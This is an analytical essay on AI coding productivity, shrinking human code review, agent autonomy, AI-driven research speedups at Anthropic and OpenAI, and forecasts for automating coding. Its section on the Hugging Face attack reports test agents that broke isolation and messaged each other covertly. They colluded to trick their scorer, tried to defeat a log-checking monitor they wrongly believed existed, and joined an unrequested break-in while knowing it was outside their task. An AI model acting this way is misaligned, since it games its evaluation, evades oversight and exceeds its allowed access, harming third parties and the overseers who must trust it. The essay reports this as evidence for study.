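By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If those had required no human effort, developers could have produced up to ten times as many pull requests in the same hours. Output rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, so an average pull request still took roughly half to two thirds as much developer time as before. This comparison ignores the growth in the size of pull requests and the time developers spend on other work, such as meetings, but it suggests that the share of code AI writes greatly overstates how much of the job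 it does unaided.

### What happened to code review

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer took on about twice as many, but automated review closed most of the gap, and the share that people reviewed fell:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
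| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same developer.

This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers reversed changes about as often as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose by two thirds. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient. Reversals and quick fixes are better measures, but they miss faults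 that nobody notices for months and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Other data suggest that reviewers elsewhere are also paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones than of the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a minority who submit very many changes. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

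*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who owned little of a project's code had their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the opposite of the pattern for work done without AI. The lighter scrutiny is hard to justify if newcomers are less able to spot an agent's mistakes.

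### From written code to released software

A pull request is an intermediate step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to see how much of the gain reaches the finished product. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a developer supervises in real time; and agents that take a task and return a pull request on their own.

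The study matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people were secretly using AI. The table shows how much more adopters produced after about five to seven months. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
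| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +25% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The combined figures add up estimates from different groups, including people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole 180% gain in commits. The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, so total output rose by a smaller percentage than these averages. At all levels of activity, however, the gains were smaller for releases than for code.

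People often adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Such timing could therefore explain only a small part of the AI gain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and people put the same effort as before into the next, output at the next stage grows by

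(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Here *θ* measures how much each stage depends on the output of the stage before it, and *ρ* measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 for *θ* and −3 for *ρ*, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort at later stages.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With these values, the formula gives a 55% increase in files and, after four more stages, a 9% increase in releases, close to the 10% in the data. Even if code were free and unlimited, the formula would give only about a 9% increase in releases, because the stages that still depend on people limit the total gain, as in Amdahl's law.

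The limit would be higher if developers spent the time they saved on reviewing and testing, which the formula doesn't account for. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified how software production really works, but it is still a useful comparison for agents. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice what unlimited code alone could achieve in the model, so they probably help with some of the later stages too. But releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and barely at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

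### From releases to users

Even released software may find no users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled, and the number of new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline. The count on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

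Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be bad, because developers still have to test and polish them and find out what people want. Or people may have no spare time for more apps and no easy way to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

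App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves and small programs that people make for their own use. Narayanan's "extreme personalization" would presumably produce mostly such software. An analysis of app stores could therefore miss much of the benefit even if it counts new apps correctly.

### Persistent bottlenecks or a temporary lag

None of these studies measures autonomy directly. METR's trials estimate how much AI helps a particular person, who may be correcting it throughout. The company and GitHub data cover many more people over a longer period, but they don't separate the effect of the tools' quality from the effects of management pressure, practice and the kinds of people who choose to use AI. Unlike benchmark scores, they do show whether gains in writing code lead to more finished work.

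The Princeton side can reasonably point out that coding tools became far more capable between 2022 and 2025, yet the gain in releases grew only from 10% to 30%. Writing code was evidently only part of the job, and the other parts did not speed up nearly as much. Faster coding also makes some of those parts harder, because reviewers have more to read and new apps face more competition.

Trend forecasters can reply that agents are moving into the later stages of development. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, but the newest agents also prepare pull requests and review other agents' work. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate. If automated review is good enough, much of the bottleneck could disappear quickly.

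The timing of the gains also supports the forecasters. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on commits was stable under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice. The 2022 adopters of autocomplete, whose model hardly changed in that period, showed no such rise. The study by He and colleagues couldn't separate practice from better models. But if Demirer and colleagues are right, models that score higher on benchmarks help people write more code at work, even if much of the gain disappears before the code is released.

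The bottlenecks also differ in how much they matter for AI research. An AI company improving its own training code doesn't need to attract app-store users, so weak demand for new apps is little evidence of how fast its research could go. Review and integration matter much more, because a subtle error in a training program can waste an expensive run.

The spread of automated review is weak evidence that agents have become more autonomous. A company can stop checking its agents' work because the work no longer needs checking, or because nobody has time. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agent-written patches that passed automatic tests, which suggests that review was still necessary for the models of 2025. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, too soon to show how well the code that nobody read will hold up. Outages, security faults and the cost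 of later changes would be better evidence of that than the number of changes that developers reverse within weeks.

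## Agents in use and inside AI laboratories

How long people leave an agent alone and how often they have to step in are more direct evidence of autonomy than the number of changes it produces. AI companies can measure both for their own products. They also have the best evidence on whether agents can do AI research, because they use agents for it every day, but outsiders can check very little of that evidence.

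### How long agents run before someone steps in

In its study of real usage, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from when the model starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the fall reflects a combination of these new users, people returning from holiday projects to smaller work tasks, and other causes it hasn't identified.

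Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes sooner without being less autonomous, and a stuck model may run for a long time without achieving anything.

Experienced users also supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each action and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the model or give it missing technical context.

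Anthropic also sampled individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of these actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when they didn't, so the true share may be lower than 73%. It could also be higher, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

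### Why permission and capability come apart

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust models they already had. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less often, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

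The overhang is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic contrasts its longest turns, of about 42 minutes, with METR's nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but it warns that the model's running time and a person's working time aren't directly comparable. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, and few people would leave a model unsupervised on a task it is as likely to fail as to complete.

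People may not let even a dependable agent act alone, because whoever delegates a job usually remains responsible for it. Agents' work is also easier to check in some fields than in others. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine and finance, checking the output may take considerable effort, which could make users slower to trust agents.

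People can also let agents act with less oversight than the agents' abilities justify. On the simplest tasks in Anthropic's sample, 87% of actions involved a person, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Agents presumably make the most mistakes on complex tasks, but those tasks have so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical. Field data on what people permit agents to do are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do, and may overstate or understate it.

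### Anthropic's measures of its own research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. This is a large change but a weak measure of autonomy. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote an even larger share of the pull requests, but output at most doubled. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint there, and Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

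Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark in which Claude must speed up code that trains a model. Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times in under a year. This doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because speed is the kind of result that a program can score and the size of the gain depends on how slow the original code was.

A third measure comes closer to measuring autonomy. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate Claude's contribution, the percentages are too high, but a constant error would not explain so steep a rise.

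None of these measures shows how much faster research as a whole is going. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026), an outside research group, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and said it did not adequately support the conclusion.

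METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone accounts for a speedup of around 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

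This is some of the strongest evidence for the forecasters, because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of code or the number of agents. But it doesn't show that the agents work alone. METR's sources at Anthropic said that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

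The estimate has other weaknesses. It relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement because the index combines results from tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

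OpenAI's figures give some support to this last point. Its researchers also use agents heavily, yet its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate for the field since late 2024, which is 14 points a year according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the comparison would understate any acceleration, but the difference is far from a doubling.

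The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Both could be right, because a company can also hire more researchers or spend more on experiments.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide speedup. If the figure were right, though, Amdahl's law would imply that AI was speeding up only about half of the work that limits Anthropic's progress. A 12-fold gain on half the work makes the whole about 1.8 times faster.

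Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. McCandlish's reason may be good, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

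### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

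The word "intern" is fair in that the definition requires direction. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

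Agents have nonetheless taken over some real work. At OpenAI, researchers now post less often in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. These declines are more convincing than token counts, because staff presumably stopped asking colleagues only once the agents' answers were good enough.

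OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full day to the total.

In November, OpenAI updated *Research acceleration* with success rates for agents working on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models.

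OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Such changes could bias the success rate upward, if researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of it, or downward, if researchers trust agents more and give them harder tasks.

The update also covers where the main ideas for new models came from. The researchers responsible for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited it with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named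 for both models.

These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea is hard to assign even between humans. They still matter because they concern research judgement, which benchmarks mostly omit and which agents handled badly in the shadow evaluations. One OpenAI researcher told the company that humans still had the better ideas, but the researcher had no confidence that this would last.

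The two companies' measures can't be combined or compared. Anthropic counts merged code and work that Claude "leads", while OpenAI counts tasks its researchers delegated, uses an AI classifier to judge whether they succeeded, and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. Both companies choose what to publish, and both have a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead. They have also argued that automated research is dangerous, and exaggerating its pace might support that argument.

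### Naam's reading of the research-task data

Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to estimate time horizons for real research. At an 80% success rate, he gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures come from ambiguous requests or broken tools rather than the model. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer than his Google figure and 33 times longer than his OpenAI figure.

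Part of this gap is expected because, as Naam acknowledges, experts on a project can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. If this difference in speed explains a factor of ten, benchmarks still overstate the horizon at OpenAI by a factor of about three.

More importantly, Naam reads OpenAI's trend as close to flat, because its 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's chart or *AI 2027*. If he is right, the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening, which is a much bigger problem for forecasters than a constant gap.

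OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this conclusion depends on using 80%. The table fits METR's curve to the two ranges of task length, using 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as their midpoints:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

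On this rough calculation, the 80% horizon barely moved, which fits Naam's reading, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon reflects little of that improvement.

The 50% figures are more trustworthy here because they lie closer to the tasks that OpenAI measured. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is an extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more. It might be right, since Naam reached the same number with data that the table leaves out, but he also had to make adjustments. The change in delegated tasks affects both rows. If researchers always give agents jobs at the edge of what they can do, success rates will rise slowly no matter how fast the agents improve.

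Agents seem to be improving at real research tasks at close to the pace of the benchmark trend, but from a much lower level, and they still seem to need supervision on work that has to be right. If so, METR's 16-hour figure doesn't describe what agents do in a laboratory. This is less damaging to the forecasters' method, because a constant gap between benchmark and research performance only delays the dates they predict.

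Naam's argument doesn't depend on time horizons. In his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons, as summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last. He says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

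### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had asked them to do. It was the year's most dramatic example of agents working without people. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

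The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They began working together to trick the program that scored them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

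The agents divided and delegated the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results might help the others. Without a person directing them, the agents together achieved things that none could have managed alone.

The project was nevertheless useless, even for the agents' own purpose. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they didn't use the method because they believed the scorer would also check their logs to see how they had found the answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents spent most of their later effort trying to defeat one that didn't exist. The research agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake when they built days of work on an early conclusion they hadn't properly tested.

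A break-in also requires less reliability than most work. If hundreds of agents try, one success is enough, and the agent that succeeds can share it with the rest. But a software or research project fails if any important part of it is wrong. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can act for days and coordinate in large numbers, but weaker evidence that they could complete an ordinary project unaided.

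It is also evidence of poor obedience, because the investigators found agents that recognized the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Cotra, who had questioned Narayanan about what would change his mind, was one of the investigators. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. A commenter on the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. The two readings don't conflict much in practice, because an agent that ignores limits whenever they get in the way of a score is dangerous whatever the reason.

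Weak containment made the attack possible, since properly isolated agents could not have worked together. OpenAI addressed containment first, temporarily shutting down the system its agents used for training, then restoring it with tighter restrictions and expanding its monitoring. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could reasonably call this a security failure of a kind that companies know how to fix. But better containment would not have stopped the agents from attempting the attack.

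It is still unclear why they tried. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants independent researchers to study after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. If rewarding agents for high scores also teaches them to ignore limits, the training that lengthens their time horizons could make them harder to trust with long tasks. Companies would then have to keep supervising agents that could otherwise work alone.

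## Forecasts of automated research and the predictions that separate the two sides

Predicting when agents will stop needing supervision requires a definite milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This definition is vague enough that two people could agree on everything happening inside a company and still disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. A commenter on the group's blog pointed out that no company faces this choice, and that losing its engineers could mean anything from catastrophe to a minor saving. The reply accepted these weaknesses but said the alternatives seemed worse.

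### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest version of the forecast extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that an automated coder would need:

months remaining = *D* × log₂(*R*/*h*)

Here *h* is today's time horizon, *R* is the required horizon and *D* is the doubling time in months. The logarithm gives the number of doublings.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours, getting there from 16 hours takes about 7 doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling. But an agent that fails half its jobs could hardly replace a company's engineers, so the AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon. If that was 3.1 hours in April, reaching 2,000 hours takes about 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at the same rate.

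The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Doublings | Months from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80%, four-month doublings, one work-year required | 9.3 | 37 | May 2029 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 28 | August 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | 9.3 | 42 | October 2029 |
| Doubling time of 6.5 months, METR's average since 2019 | 9.3 | 61 | April 2031 |
| Three work-years required | 10.9 | 44 | November 2029 |
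| 125 work-years required | 16.3 | 65 | September 2031 |
| Horizon on real work only a tenth as long | 12.7 | 51 | June 2030 |

A constant tenfold gap between test tasks and real work delays the date by just 13 months. But if the horizon on real work doubled only every eight months, the wait would be more than six years.

It is also unclear which tasks count as real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on a class of easily verified software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite; its author had expected a factor of four. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months. The date could therefore move by well over a year in either direction, depending on how much of an AI company's engineering is easy to check.

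The required horizon is the least certain of the three numbers. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's estimate is 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland says that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must do are shorter. They also count time differently for projects on which many people work in parallel. Kokotajlo further argues that an AI needs only to reach "escape velocity", the point where its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it has to do. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument. A 125-fold difference between two close colleagues suggests that the time horizon is a poor guide to what it would take to replace a programmer.

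### Whether each doubling gets easier

In the group's full model, Lifland's longer requirement delays the automated coder by 14 months, compared with 31 months under the simple formula. He started with Kokotajlo's settings, which put the automated coder in June 2028. Changing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028, and then raising the requirement to 125 years moved it to December 2029.

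Most of the difference presumably comes from assuming that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this assumption. AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so their time horizon will be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend must speed up at some point.

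The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show when the speedup will start or how strong it will be, and modest differences in strength have enormous effects. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the last:

| Each doubling takes | One work-year required | 125 work-years required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 25 months | 33 months |
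| The same time | 37 months | 65 months |
| 10% more time | 57 months | 149 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement about the required horizon hardly matters if each doubling continues to take less time than the last, but it matters a great deal if each takes more.

The forecast depends most on whether time horizons grow at a steady or accelerating rate. Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings gave an automated coder in 2029 with accelerating growth and in 2034 with steady growth. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, reports an even larger effect in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where the setting for how much harder or easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that researchers have defined time horizons too poorly to estimate this setting.

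Horizons have grown faster since 2024. In December, Kokotajlo thought this was more likely a temporary boost from reinforcement learning than the predicted acceleration, because scores had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow this way. He expected benchmark progress to slow within a year or two. It hadn't slowed by April, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

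In the full model, growth also slows as companies run short of chips, money, energy and people to hire, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. These effects are realistic, but the group says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa counts 33 settings in all.

### How the forecasts have moved

The December model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had, more because of corrections to the model than new evidence. With Lifland's settings, the predicted date moved back about five years. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug that exaggerated the intermediate speedups. Another year came from including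 computing power for experiments as a limit on progress.

The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited the faster growth in horizons and the success of Claude Code, which had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. They also gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner.

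In its August update, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter. Brendan Halstead, who wrote the update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The project's list of posts showed no further timelines update as of 24 November.

The group deserves credit for publishing its corrections and for revising in both directions. But changing the model moved the date by as much as five years, and a few months of new data moved it by about 18 months, so a median of mid-2028 should have a very wide margin of error. The forecasters' own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo's December forecast gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050.

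### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August, the group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The quantity it extrapolates is uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help:

months remaining = *D* × log₂((*U*_required − 1)/(*U*_now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. The required uplift affects this date much less than the required horizon did. Raising the uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

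The assumed value of today's uplift affects the forecast more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower result from METR's second trial of developers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that value would delay the forecast arrival of the automated coder to about April 2030, while starting from 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April, would move it up to September 2027.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes from Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure was a median among very heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one was a geometric mean. Taken at face value, the answers imply a doubling time of two months. The forecasters adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

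They argue that staff probably exaggerate, but that this affects the trend only if the exaggeration is growing. That is true if people overstate the gain from AI by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true uplift went from 0.83 to 2.67. AI would then have been slowing them down at first, so uplift minus one would have started out negative and would have no doubling time.

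Better data on uplift are scarce. Epoch AI examined contributors' daily output in one software repository up to June 2026 and found signs of uplift. But it had to use language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and says this falls short of causal evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7, and Kokotajlo took that estimate into account. According to the title of an article on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a real fourfold gain at Anthropic would radically shorten the writer's timelines. Uplift may well be a better measure to extrapolate than time horizons, but nobody has yet measured it nearly as carefully.

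A commenter on the August update asked why a large speedup for human programmers should mean that a company could do without them. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speedup requires agents to take over at least 95% of the work, but the remaining work could still be indispensable. The group's model assumes that full automation will eventually happen, since the share of coding that agents can automate follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. The forecasters find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. Agents may eventually match people at all of these tasks, but the two sides disagree mostly about whether that will happen by 2028.

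The group's third method extrapolates revenue. In its data, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue shows that people find AI useful enough to pay for. But revenue depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, and customers also pay for tools that need supervision.

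All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the uncertain numbers in each method himself. The group acknowledges that it might have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views, though members mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

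The forecasters also compare events with their scenario, *AI 2027*. In April, they estimated that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. In August, they estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In the scenario, an automated coder arrives around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027, and at 60%, after 35 months, in March 2028.

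These percentages don't show the scenario's most important shortfall, which is in how much AI speeds up research. That measure has fallen much further behind the scenario than the others have, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so the scenario started from too high a level. In *AI 2027*, this speedup drives nearly everything that happens after 2026. If the normal-technology view is right, one would expect benchmark scores to arrive on schedule without the speedup.

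More recent evidence makes the shortfall look smaller. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's investigation at Anthropic, published after the August grading, implies that AI made the company's progress around 1.7 times as fast over the year from October 2025. That is close to the scenario's path for most of 2026 but still far from the threefold speedup. The comparison is loose because METR's estimate covers only one company.

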